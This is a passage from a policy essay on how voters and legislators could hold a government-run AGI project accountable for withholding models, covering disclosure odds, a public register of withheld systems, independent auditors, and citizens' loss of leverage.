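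But voters can punish a broken promise only if they notice it. An ally with a written agreement knows when a delivery is late, whereas voters may have only a general promise of benefits and may not know that the drug-design model exists. If there is a one in five chance that they will find out, the government's expected penalty is 10. Since 30 + 10 is less than 60, it breaks the promise. At three in five, the expected penalty is 30 and the government is just willing to keep the promise. More openness could therefore protect the public as much as a new way to punish the government.

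The June order was easy for voters to notice because they lost access to Fable 5. A state project would more often withhold a model that nobody outside the project had used. The four members of Congress who asked for the technical evaluations knew which model to ask about, but legislators might not know this if the model had never been released.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares how well the public could discuss the safety of new models under different levels of secrecy. If the project published all its research, debate would be very well informed. If it published redacted reports, the quality of debate would depend on what officials removed. If it kept its methods secret, there would be no informed public debate about safety, and voters would have to trust the officials whose decisions they were supposed to judge.

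A project could help voters without publishing its research. It could list the kinds of system it was withholding, with a general reason for each, the office responsible and the date of the next review. An entry saying that the government was withholding a drug-design model because of biological risk would help a rival only slightly if it already suspected this. The entry would let patients' groups question the decision and prepare for the review. Officials might leave the most important system off the list, so someone independent would have to check it. The auditors proposed in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* could do this if they reported to the legislature as well as to the project's managers.

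Many voters may approve of the government keeping a powerful model from foreigners, even allies, and may want the profits spent at home. Stronger democratic control could therefore make promises to American patients more reliable but promises to Ghana less reliable.

Voters could also lose leverage over time. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. If AGI did most of the work and the project supplied much of the state's income, strikes would put far less pressure on the government, and the public would depend more on elections and courts. Forethought lists a lower risk of AI-enabled dictatorship among the advantages of an international project over an American one. Allied governments on the international project's board would see information that American voters could not, and would have a reason to raise the alarm if the project withheld a model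 from both groups.
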